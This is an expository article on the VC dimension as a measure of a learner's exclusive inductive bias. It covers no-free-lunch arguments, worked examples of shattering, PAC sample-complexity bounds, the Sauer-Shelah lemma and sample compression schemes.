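# The VC dimension as a measure of exclusive inductive bias, and how well it predicts generalisation

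## Exclusive bias and how the VC dimension measures it

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a set of classification rules is. Its value is a whole number or infinity. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose work around 1970 helped found statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples.

A learner is an algorithm that receives labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and outputs a rule for labelling new ones. The true rule behind the labels is the target concept, and the set of all rules the learner can output is its hypothesis class. A rule's training error is the share of the received examples that it labels wrongly, and its true error is the probability that it labels a new example wrongly. A learner that only stores its examples has zero training error but is useless on new ones. A learner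 generalises when its rule has a low true error.

A learner can generalise only if it favours some rules over others before seeing any examples. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. An exclusive bias is an inductive bias that excludes some rules entirely, and the VC dimension measures how strong it is.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Counting shows why a learner needs a bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider the 19^19 functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose a learner observes that the target function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends 0 to 0. But the observations fix only three of the 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) still fit. For each of the 19 possible outputs, exactly 19^15 of these functions (about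 15 quintillion) send 0 to that output. The split is just as even at every other unseen input.

More observations of the same kind do not favour any one value at an unseen input. After 18 of them, 19 functions still fit, one for each possible value at the last input. A learner that treats all functions alike can therefore only guess at a new input, and a learner that prefers some functions gains on some exactly what it loses on others. Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) reached the same conclusion in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, arguing that without bias a learner classifies unobserved cases no better than random guessing.

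Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for yes-or-no labels and randomly drawn examples, and their proof motivates the definition of the VC dimension. The proof considers 2m equally probable points, all 2^(2m) ways of labelling them, and a learner that receives m examples. The learner sees at most m different points, so at least half remain unseen. For any unseen point, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that point. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner outputs the same rule for both, and at that point the rule is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs on half of the unseen points, which is at least a quarter of all the points. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, so every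 learner has a target on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though another learner that always outputs that target would make no mistakes.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot show which functions tend to turn up, because a record of past problems is itself a set of observations. If we treat each past problem as an input and its complete solution as the output, the same count applies one level up, and every function remains equally well represented among the candidates for the next problem. However, a learner does not need to do well on all possible functions. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, note that the no-free-lunch results average uniformly over every problem, and that one learner can still beat another on the problems that actually arise. That seems right, and it is why machine learning works. Success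 therefore depends on how well a learner's bias matches its problem.

### Excluding rules and ranking them

Tom Mitchell gave the word "bias" its technical sense in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined it as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than agreement with the examples. Utgoff's *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1986) supplied much of the vocabulary for comparing biases.

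*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth's textbook, illustrates an exclusive bias with a program that learns which articles a user will read. Each article has four yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is about crime. The program considers only conjunctions, which are rules that join conditions with "and", such as "crime and not music". Four attributes allow 16 kinds of article and therefore 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules, of which only 82 are conjunctions. (A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each attribute, which gives 3^4 = 81, and one more rule rejects everything.) After the program has seen five kinds of article, 2,048 of the unrestricted rules would still fit. For any kind it has not seen, half of those rules would predict that the user reads the article and half that the user skips it. Because the program considers only conjunctions,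 it can already predict that the user will skip an article about music but not crime, a combination it has not seen.

Decision-tree learners illustrate the alternative, preferential bias, which ranks hypotheses without removing any. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a label, and with enough questions it can represent any rule over yes-or-no attributes. Decision-tree learners generalise because they prefer small trees to large ones. In a set of lecture notes, Riddle (1998) describes the contrast in terms of search. ID3, a decision-tree algorithm, searches part of a complete hypothesis space, from simple to complex, while the Candidate-Elimination algorithm for conjunctions searches all of an incomplete one. Riddle calls preferential bias more desirable. Large neural networks have since sharpened the dispute over whether a learner needs to exclude any hypotheses. Many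 learners have both kinds of bias, such as one that considers only linear functions and then tunes its parameters to reach a particular one.

Exclusive biases differ in strength and in correctness. By Utgoff's definitions, as Gordon and desJardins report them, a strong bias leaves a small hypothesis class and a weak bias leaves a large one. A bias is correct if the class contains the target concept. Utgoff and Mitchell describe an incorrect bias in a program that learned when to apply a method for solving integrals. The method worked on odd powers of the cosine, but the program's language had terms only for integers and real numbers, not for odd integers, so it could not express the right rule. Sometimes an incorrect bias is discovered because no available rule fits the examples. If the user in the textbook's example reads an article with music and no crime, every conjunction fails, so either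 the bias is incorrect or somebody recorded the example wrongly.

An incorrect bias can also stay hidden, and the functions on 19 numbers show how. Let all arithmetic wrap round after 18, so that 19 counts as 0, 20 as 1, and so on. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two hypothesis classes:

- the linear rules, a₁x + a₀
- the rules x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀

In both classes a₁ and a₀ can each take 19 values, so both contain 361 functions and both biases are equally strong. Each class contains exactly one function that fits the three observations. In the linear class it is x, which sends 0 to 0. In the cubic class it is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which agrees with x at 4, 8 and 11 because the product is zero there, and which sends 0 to 9. If the target is x, the learner with the linear class makes no mistakes, while the learner with the cubic class fits the training data but is wrong on all 16 remaining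 inputs. If the target is the cubic function, the results are reversed.

The cubic class was built to suit the data. If the observations had fallen at 4, 8 and 12, no member of the class would have matched x on all three. This is a natural objection to the class, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it depends on a prior sense of which rules are natural, without which the two cases are formally symmetric. Low polynomial degree is not a safe guide to what is natural either. Rounding a number down to the nearest multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

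A learner could keep both rival functions by admitting every polynomial up to the third degree, a class of 19^4 = 130,321 members. After the same three observations, 19 members still fit, and each gives a different answer at 0, so the learner would have to guess. A fourth observation would leave only one. A weaker bias is correct for more targets but requires more examples. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calls this a major problem of machine learning, since the class must be large enough to contain a solution but small enough to generalise reliably from a reasonable number of examples.

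### From counting rules to counting labellings

The number of rules in a class is a reasonable measure of the strength of the bias when the class is finite, but not when it is infinite. For example, the class of rules "x is below a" has one rule for every real number a, yet Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a learner restricted to these thresholds generalises well from a modest number of examples. Most of the rules differ only on points outside the data, so they fit the data equally well.

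Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, therefore counted the different ways a class of rules can label a finite set of points. A labelling assigns yes or no to every point, so m points have 2^m possible labellings. Two rules that agree on all the points produce the same labelling and count once. The growth function of a class is the largest number of labellings it can produce on m points, over all choices of those points. Thresholds on a line can produce m + 1 labellings, because the labelling depends only on how many of the points lie below the threshold. At the other extreme, Vapnik and Chervonenkis consider the class of all open subsets of a line segment. These sets can pick out any selection of the points, so the growth function is 2^m for every m.

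A class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of them. The VC dimension of the class, written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, d is infinite.

The no-free-lunch argument explains why shattering matters. The argument lets the target be any labelling of 2m points. A learner that excludes rules faces only targets in its class, assuming that its bias is correct. If the class still shatters some set of 2m points, every labelling of that set remains possible, so the argument applies unchanged and the labels of one half of the points carry no information about the other half. On a set that the class does not shatter, some labellings are impossible, and the labels already received may rule out one of the answers for a later point.

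The definition requires only that some set of d points be shattered, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses the consequence for proofs. One shattered set of four points is enough to show that d is at least 4, but showing that d is less than 5 requires proving that the class shatters no set of five points.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found that either a class produces all 2^m labellings for every m, or a fixed power of m eventually limits their number. The Sauer-Shelah lemma gives the exact upper bound in terms of d, and guarantees about learning depend on it.

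*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) connected the VC dimension with artificial intelligence researchers' discussions of bias. It defined the numerical bias of a learning algorithm as the VC dimension of its effective hypothesis space, so a lower number means a stronger bias. The effective space contains the hypotheses that the algorithm can reach, given the kind of target and the number of examples. This space can be much smaller than the set of rules the algorithm's language can express, so a preference for short rules can count as an exclusion if it reliably prevents the algorithm from outputting long ones.

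### Worked examples

*The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a chapter of a textbook by Kearns and Vazirani, works through several geometric classes.

In the class of intervals on a line, each rule answers yes inside an interval and no outside. For any two points, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters the pair. With three points, no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one. The class therefore produces only seven of the eight labellings, and d = 2. The share of labellings it can produce keeps falling as points are added. An interval that covers any points covers a run of neighbouring ones, and ten points contain 10 runs of length one, 9 of length two, and so on down to a single run of length ten. Those 55 runs, plus the case where the interval misses every point, give 56 labellings out of a possible 1,024. On twenty points the class produces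 211 labellings out of more than a million.

A straight-line rule in the plane answers yes on one side of the line and no on the other. Three points that form a triangle can be shattered, because a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. No set of four points can be shattered. If the points form a four-sided figure with no point inside, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Hence d = 3. In a space of n dimensions, where flat surfaces replace lines, d is n + 1.

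Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, which label points inside them yes and points outside them no, have VC dimension d = 4. They can shatter four points placed like the tips of a plus sign, because each side can move independently to include or leave out one tip. They cannot shatter any set of five points. Choosing a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point uses at most four of the five, and any rectangle that contains the chosen points must also contain the rest. No rectangle can therefore label one of the remaining points no and all the others yes. Some sets of four points cannot be shattered either, for instance when one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, but the definition requires only one shattered set of four.

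Conjunctions over n yes-or-no attributes have VC dimension d = n, for n ≥ 2. The lower bound comes from a set of n points, where point i has every attribute true except attribute i. For any subset of these points, the conjunction that requires exactly the attributes its points lack rejects the subset and accepts the rest, because each point in the subset lacks one required attribute and every other point has them all. The class therefore shatters the set.

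For the upper bound, suppose that the class shattered n + 1 points. Then for each point some conjunction would reject it and accept all the others, and that conjunction must contain a condition that is false at that point and true at every other. This gives n + 1 conditions on only n attributes, so two of them concern the same attribute. They cannot be the same condition, because each is false at its own point and true at the other's. So they are opposites, one requiring the attribute and the other forbidding it. But with n at least 2 there is a third point, and both conditions would have to be true there, which is impossible. (With a single attribute there is no third point, and d is 2.)

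Haussler considers a wider class of conjunctions over n attributes, whose conditions may also be ranges such as "size between 5 and 12", and shows that its VC dimension is at most 2n. Intervals and rectangles are the cases n = 1 and n = 2, and both reach this bound. If a conjunction may use at most k conditions, Haussler's bound grows only with the logarithm of n, so a limit on length is a strong bias when there are many attributes and few of them matter.

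For any finite class H, d is at most log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of rules, because shattering d points requires 2^d labellings and each needs its own rule. The bound is often loose. Ten attributes allow 3^10 + 1 = 59,050 conjunctions, so log₂|H| is just under 16, while d is 10. For a million different thresholds on a line, log₂|H| is about 20 and d is 1.

So far, the VC dimension of each geometric class has equalled the number of quantities that fix a rule: two endpoints for an interval, three coefficients for a line, four sides for a rectangle. This does not hold in general. Zhao gives the standard counterexample, a class that has infinite VC dimension but only one adjustable number, a. Its rules output yes where sin(ax) is positive and no elsewhere.

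A suitable choice of a can give any labels to the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, however many points there are. The value of a is π times a whole number whose last digit is 1. The tens digit is 1 if the first point should get a no and 0 if it should get a yes, the hundreds digit is set in the same way for the second point, and so on. For the labels no, yes, no, this gives a = 1011π. The sine is then negative at 0.1, where it equals sin(101.1π), positive at 0.01, where it equals sin(10.11π), and negative at 0.001, where it equals sin(1.011π). The method works because digits to the left of a point's own digit add only full turns of the wave, and digits to the right add less than half a turn. A single real number can encode labels for any number of points because it can have any number of digits.

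| Hypothesis class | Numbers that fix a rule | Rules in the class | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | infinitely many | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | infinitely many | 2 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 | infinitely many | 3 |
| Axis-parallel rectangles | 4 | infinitely many | 4 |
| Convex polygons with k sides | 2k | infinitely many | 2k + 1 |
| Conjunctions over n ≥ 2 attributes | n choices of require, forbid or ignore | 3^n + 1 | n |
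| Sine waves of adjustable frequency | 1 | infinitely many | infinite |

Parameter counts can also mislead by overstating how flexible a class is. If the threshold a is written as a sum of a thousand adjustable numbers, the class has a thousand parameters, but its VC dimension is still 1 because it contains the same threshold functions.

### The two parts of a learner's error

Suppose that a learner outputs the rule in its class with the lowest training error, a strategy known as empirical risk minimisation. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the true error of that rule into two parts:

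true error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the true error of the best rule in the class. It results from the exclusion itself, so more examples do not reduce it. It is zero if the class contains a perfect rule. The estimation error is the rest of the chosen rule's true error. It arises because a finite sample may make an inferior rule look better than the best one, and it depends on the number of examples and on how flexible the class is.

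Their running example is a learner that uses axis-parallel rectangles to predict from a papaya's colour and hardness whether it will taste good. If the good papayas lie roughly within a rectangle of colour and hardness, the approximation error is small. A class with more complex shapes could lower it further, but the learner would need more papayas to find the right shape.

The VC dimension d gives information about the estimation error but not the approximation error. When d is finite, the estimation error shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, whatever their distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof that d cannot provide information about the approximation error. They take any yes-or-no rule f and reverse the answer of every rule in the class wherever f answers yes. On any set of points, different labellings remain different, so their number stays the same and the changed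 class shatters the same sets as the original. The VC dimension is therefore the same for every choice of f, although the choice can change the approximation error.

For example, we could choose f by tossing a coin for each of a million points on a line, then apply it to the class of intervals. The scrambled class still has d = 2, so every guarantee that depends only on d applies to it just as it does to the intervals. But if the target is an ordinary interval, almost every coin sequence leaves all the scrambled rules wrong on close to half of the points. The learner's training error will also be near one half, so it accurately estimates the true error, which is high.

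A hypothesis class is most restricted when it contains only one rule, such as "every papaya tastes good". Its VC dimension is 0 because the rule gives each point only one label, and its estimation error is zero even with no training data. Its true error is the share of papayas that taste bad, and more samples do not reduce it.

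## Proofs for clean examples: a finite VC dimension is sufficient and necessary

A problem is realizable when the hypothesis class contains a rule that makes no mistakes. All of the learner's error is then estimation error. If d is finite, a number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough to reduce this error to a given level for any distribution, but if d is infinite, no fixed number works for every distribution. The proofs below assume that every label is correct, because mislabelled examples need a different argument.

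### Valiant's definition of learning

These proofs use a definition of learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whose *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) treats learning as acquiring a program without explicit programming. The learner can request random examples of the concept, such as objects that are tables, drawn from a distribution it does not know. It can also choose a case and ask an oracle, perhaps a human expert, whether the concept applies.

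A class of concepts is learnable in Valiant's sense if a single algorithm works for every concept in the class and every distribution. For any h the user chooses, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, output a rule that accepts no negative examples and rejects at most a fraction 1/h of the positive ones. Its running time may grow only polynomially with h, the size of the target concept and the number of attributes.

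Valiant remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise than one h, and later authors used two. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gave essentially the version now in general use, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The examples may be positive or negative, and the rule may err in either direction. A learner succeeds on a class if for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 there is a number m(ε, δ) such that, for every target concept in the class and every distribution, m(ε, δ) random examples are enough for the learner to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with true error at most ε.

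The number m is fixed before the target and the distribution, so it depends only on ε and δ and must be large enough even for the target and distribution that are hardest for the learner. The smallest such m is the learner's sample complexity.

A guarantee can hold for all distributions at once because the same distribution produces both the training examples and the later test cases, so a kind of case that the learner has probably missed will rarely come up. Valiant illustrates this with an urn that contains marbles of S types in unknown proportions. If someone draws 2h(S + ln h) marbles at random, then with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the types they have not seen make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that takes about 2,900 marbles, whatever the proportions.

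### Finite classes

Suppose that the hypothesis class H is finite and that the learner outputs any rule that fits all its examples. Such a learner is consistent. Call a rule bad if its true error is greater than ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

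m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, every bad rule has probably misclassified at least one, so the learner can safely pick any rule that fits them all.

If each example has ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 59,050 conjunctions, whose natural logarithm is about 11. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 140 examples, so the learner reaches 90% accuracy after seeing at most 14% of the 1,024 possible inputs. The class of all Boolean functions on the same attributes has 2^1,024 members, and the formula gives 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of possible inputs. Learning this class involves no real generalisation, because memorising is as good a method as any. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner that only memorises will probably have seen 90% of them after roughly 2,500 random draws.

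The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.1, doubling the number of rules costs about seven more examples.

### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

For an infinite class, ln|H| is infinite and the formula gives nothing. The growth function, which counts labellings instead of rules, can take its place if it grows slowly enough. The Sauer-Shelah lemma shows that it does. On m points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

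C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. When m is at least d, this sum is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. Intervals on a line have d = 2, and for ten points the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, which is exactly the number of labellings that intervals produce. Rectangles have d = 4, so on 100 points they produce at most about 4 million labellings out of a possible 10^30.

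The proof in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* removes one point at a time. When one of the m points, x, is set aside, each labelling that the class produces on the other m − 1 points extends to x in either one way or two. It extends in two ways when the class contains rules that produce that labelling but disagree at x. The number of labellings on all m points is therefore the number on the other m − 1 points plus the number that extend in two ways.

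The labellings that extend both ways form a class with VC dimension at most d − 1, because if that class shattered d points, the original class would shatter those points together with x, which is impossible. So the largest count for m points and dimension d is at most the count for m − 1 points and dimension d plus the count for m − 1 points and dimension d − 1. Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, and applying it repeatedly gives the sum above.

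### The second-sample argument

The earlier proof fails if we replace |H| with the growth function, because the labellings that matter depend on which points are in the sample, and the points that make a rule bad lie outside it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by imagining a second sample, in a proof they drafted in 1966 and published in 1971. Their theorem covers the more general question of when the frequencies of all events in a class approach their true probabilities together. Kearns and Vazirani's chapter gives a version for consistent learners, with the following steps.

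1. Each rule has an error region, the set of points where it disagrees with the target. The error regions have the same VC dimension d as the class. A consistent learner can output a bad rule only if its m examples miss an error region of probability greater than ε altogether. Call this event A.

2. Imagine m further examples. If the first sample has missed such a region, the second should hit it about εm times. By Chebyshev's inequality, it hits the region at least εm/2 times with probability at least one half, provided that m is at least 8/ε. Let B be the event that the first sample misses a bad region and the second hits the same region at least εm/2 times. Then the probability of A is at most twice the probability of B.

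3. Event B concerns only 2m points. On those points the error regions pick out at most (2em/d)^d different subsets, by the Sauer-Shelah lemma, even if the class is infinite.

4. Drawing two samples of m is the same as drawing 2m points and dealing them at random into two halves. Take a subset that contains at least εm/2 of the points. All of its members must land in the second half if the first sample is to miss it, and the probability of that is at most 2^(−εm/2).

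5. Adding up over all the subsets, the probability of A is at most 2(2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

As m increases, (2em/d)^d grows as a fixed power of m while 2^(−εm/2) shrinks exponentially, so their product eventually falls below any δ > 0. The number of examples needed is at most of the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + (d/ε) ln(1/ε). The guarantee holds for any distribution because, at the fourth step, the random dealing into halves works the same way for any 2m points.

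Blumer and colleagues give explicit constants. For any consistent learner, it is enough to have m at least as large as both

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

### How many examples rectangles need

Blumer and colleagues use rectangles to represent a concept such as "medium build" in men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet. With d = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their general formula gives about 2,250 examples. The number is this large partly because the formula is simplified, and solving the inequality in the fifth step numerically gives about 930.

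A direct argument shows that far fewer examples are enough. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the target, so the learner can err only in the space between the two. We can mark off a strip with probability ε/4 along the inside of each of the target's four sides. If every strip contains at least one example, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, and its error is less than ε. All m examples miss a given strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so at least one strip is empty with probability at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is at most δ when m is at least (4/ε) ln(4/δ), or 176 examples.

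The general bound is about thirteen times as large because it holds for every class with d = 4 and for every consistent learner, including one that outputs the largest rectangle that avoids all the negative examples. The argument with strips relies on the shape of rectangles and on one particular learner. Blumer and colleagues remark that it is not clear how to extend it to circles or to rectangles at any angle, both of which the general theorem covers.

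### Why a finite VC dimension is necessary

If d is infinite, then for every m the class shatters some set of 2m points, and the no-free-lunch argument gives a target in the class on which the learner's average error after m examples is at least 1/4. An error that averages 1/4 must exceed 1/8 at least one time in seven, so no number of examples gives ε = 1/8 with δ = 0.1. Together with the upper bound, this yields the central result of Blumer and colleagues, that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. (A weaker definition, under which the number of examples may depend on the target, admits some classes with infinite d.)

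For finite d, the same reasoning gives a minimum number of examples. Also in 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that every learner needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples, provided that d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. The bound applies to learners with unlimited computing power, and to learners that may output rules from outside the class.

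Their proof constructs a difficult distribution on d points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 points share the remaining 8ε equally. Most of the examples the learner receives are copies of the common point, which carry no information about the rare ones. Because the class shatters the points, the labels of the rare points already seen give no information about the labels of the others. A learner that has seen at most half of the rare points therefore mislabels at least a quarter of them on average, so its average error is at least 2ε. If it gets the common point right, its error cannot exceed 8ε, so its error must be greater than ε more than one time in seven.

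Among (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of only (d − 1)/4 are rare points. The learner sees at most half of the rare points with probability greater than 7δ, so it fails with probability greater than δ.

Both bounds on the number of examples grow in proportion to d, but they are too far apart to give a good estimate of the number itself. For d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is 313 examples and the explicit upper bound is about 562,000. For rectangles at the same ε and δ, the lower bound is less than one example. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues say that they made no serious attempt to find the best constants. Neither formula is much help in deciding how much data to collect for a particular problem, but comparing two classes by their d is better justified, at least for worst-case targets and distributions.

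### Removing the last logarithm

Apart from constants, the general upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of ln(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some learner could always avoid this factor. They cited a result by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that, for every d, there are classes on which some consistent learners need the extra factor, so choosing an arbitrary consistent learner would not be enough.

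An example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 99 equally likely points, and the class contains every rule that answers yes on at most ten of them, so that d = 10. Suppose also that the target answers no everywhere. A perverse but consistent learner could answer yes on ten points it has not seen, giving an error of 10/99, just over 0.1. It can keep doing this until fewer than ten points remain unseen, which takes around 230 random draws. A learner that answers no on every unseen point would make no mistakes on this target from the start. In general, the number of draws needed to bring the perverse learner's error down to ε is close to (d/ε) ln(1/ε), because the last few unseen points take a long time to turn up.

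A better learner therefore could not simply output an arbitrary consistent rule. Steve Hanneke found one in 2016. It trains a consistent learner on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting rules. It needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the lower bounds. Simpler methods followed, and in 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, a popular technique from the 1990s that takes a vote among rules trained on random resamples of the data, is also optimal. The vote can produce a rule outside the original class, so the best guarantee for a restricted class comes from a learner that is not strictly bound by the restriction.

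### A number for the bias of AI programs

Haussler's numerical bias is the VC dimension of the rules that a program can reach. The theorems above convert this number into an upper limit on how many examples the program needs. Haussler used it to compare three ways for a program to learn a conjunction of p conditions when each example has n attributes.

The simplest program finds, for each attribute, the narrowest condition that all the positive examples satisfy, and joins these conditions with "and". It can produce every conjunction, so its numerical bias can be as high as 2n, where n is the number of attributes, and the bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to n.

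A program that always outputs the shortest consistent conjunction never uses more than p conditions, and its numerical bias is at most 4p log₂(4p√n). For p = 3 and 1,000 attributes, this bound is about 103, compared with 2,000 for the simple program. With a million attributes, it rises only to about 163, while the simple program's bound rises to two million.

However, Haussler proved that finding the shortest consistent conjunction is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method. Each available condition eliminates some of the negative examples. The program has to find the fewest conditions that together eliminate all of them, which is the minimum set cover problem.

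Haussler's third program is greedy. It repeatedly adds the condition that eliminates the most remaining negative examples. Suppose there are six negative examples, and condition A eliminates numbers 1, 3 and 5, B eliminates 2, 4 and 6, and C eliminates 1, 2, 3 and 4. The greedy program starts with C and then needs both A and B, although A and B alone would be enough. But if a conjunction of p conditions fits a sample of m examples, the greedy program finds one with at most p ln m + 1 conditions.

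Because this limit grows with m, the program can reach more rules as it receives more data. Haussler uses a theorem by Blumer and colleagues, which shows that learning still succeeds as long as the numerical bias grows more slowly than the sample size, for instance like its square root. Logarithmic growth easily meets that condition, and the resulting bound is not much worse than the one for the shortest conjunction. The bound also holds for any other method that finds an equally short conjunction for a sample of the required size.

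The guarantee for short conjunctions depends on some short rule being correct. If the target needs many conditions, p is large and the advantage over the simple program disappears. In a 1988 paper, Haussler applied the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues to learning algorithms of this kind.

### When a larger class is easier to compute with

A stronger bias reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but it can make the computation harder. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues describe a case in which the learner needs less computing time when it uses a larger class than the one that contains the targets.

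The targets are 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, which join three conjunctions with "or", such as "(crime and short) or music or (sport and recent)". Their VC dimension is proportional to n, the number of attributes, so learning one takes few examples. But finding a 3-term DNF formula that fits the data is NP-hard.

Any such rule can also take another form. Choose one condition from each of the three conjunctions, join them with "or", and do this in every possible way. The example becomes

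- crime or music or sport
- crime or music or recent
- short or music or sport
- short or music or recent

and an article satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies all four lines. A rule of this form, with at most three conditions in each line, is a 3-CNF formula, for conjunctive normal form. Formulas of this kind were among the classes that Valiant showed how to learn in 1984, and the method is simple. The learner starts with every possible line of up to three conditions and deletes each line that some positive example violates. The lines of the true rule always survive, so the learner never answers yes wrongly.

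A learner that outputs 3-CNF formulas needs more examples, because the VC dimension of that class grows as n³ for n attributes. For 100 attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula gives about 3,300 examples for a learner that outputs 3-term DNF formulas. It gives about 9 million for a learner that outputs 3-CNF formulas, which can draw on about 1.3 million possible clauses of up to three literals. Both figures are upper bounds, but they indicate how much more data 3-CNF needs. A user with plenty of data and limited computing time would choose 3-CNF.

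In other cases no known enlargement helps. The rules that small logic circuits can compute have a modest VC dimension, because there are not very many small circuits. Valiant pointed out that the encryption function of a good cipher, with its key built in, is one of these rules. A learner that could find such rules efficiently from examples could therefore break the cipher. If secure ciphers exist, no efficient learner can do this, although a learner with unlimited time could find a good approximation from a few examples. Blumer and colleagues accordingly give two conditions for efficient learning with rules from the class itself. The VC dimension must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of attributes, and an efficient algorithm, possibly a randomised one, must exist for finding a rule consistent with the examples.

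### Compressing the sample

The learner that outputs the smallest rectangle around its positive examples needs only four of them, one for each side. Someone who receives those four points can redraw the rectangle and label every example in the original sample correctly. This is a sample compression scheme, in which a compressor selects at most k examples, and may add a short string of bits, from which a reconstructor produces a rule that fits the whole sample. The limits on the number of examples and bits must not depend on the size of the sample.

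Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and proved that any class with such a scheme is PAC learnable. Their proof resembles the one for finite classes. Once the positions of the selected examples are fixed, say the 3rd, 17th, 40th and 92nd, the rule they determine does not depend on the other m − 4 examples. Those examples therefore act as a fresh test, which a bad rule passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−4). Summing over all possible choices of positions bounds the probability that any bad rule passes. For rectangles with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this argument requires 205 examples, compared with 176 for the direct argument and 2,250 for the general theorem.

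Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the reverse question, whether every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to d is enough. For a long time, the size of the known general schemes grew with the logarithm of m. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first general scheme whose size did not depend on m, but its size was exponential in d.

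In November 2026 a proof from Google reduced the exponential bound to a nearly quadratic one. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Cogentic, a system of cooperating AI agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof without hints about which approach might work. Its first scheme had a size of about d^16, which it improved in stages to d^6, d^3 and finally the published bound. The run cost about $344 at Google's prices, and the human authors then simplified the proof.

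In this scheme, the compressor and the reconstructor agree in advance on an order for all the rules in the class. The compressor sends a set W of points from the sample, which divides the class into cells, where two rules are in the same cell if they agree on every point of W. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, there are at most (|W| + 1)^d cells. The reconstructor takes the first rule from each cell and outputs a weighted vote among these rules. To set the weights, the compressor sends O(d log d) further examples with their labels, choosing each in turn as the point where the current vote is worst. The reconstructor repeats the adjustments and arrives at the same vote.

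This works if the candidates can be weighted so that, at every point of the sample, the rules that err there hold at most a quarter of the weight. To find such a W, the compressor starts with W empty and puts all the weight on one rule that fits the sample. In each round it shifts weight towards rules that come early in the agreed order, while allowing only a little more error at any point. If the first rules of the cells then hold at least a quarter of the weight, it can stop. Otherwise it adds a batch of new points to W. Either one last large batch brings the first rules up to a quarter of the weight and ends the process, or a batch of about d log d points divides the cells further and raises the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the cells, by at least 1/128 of a bit. The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, which is small by the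 Sauer-Shelah lemma, so the process ends after about d log d rounds. Multiplying the number of rounds by the points per round gives about d² log² d points.

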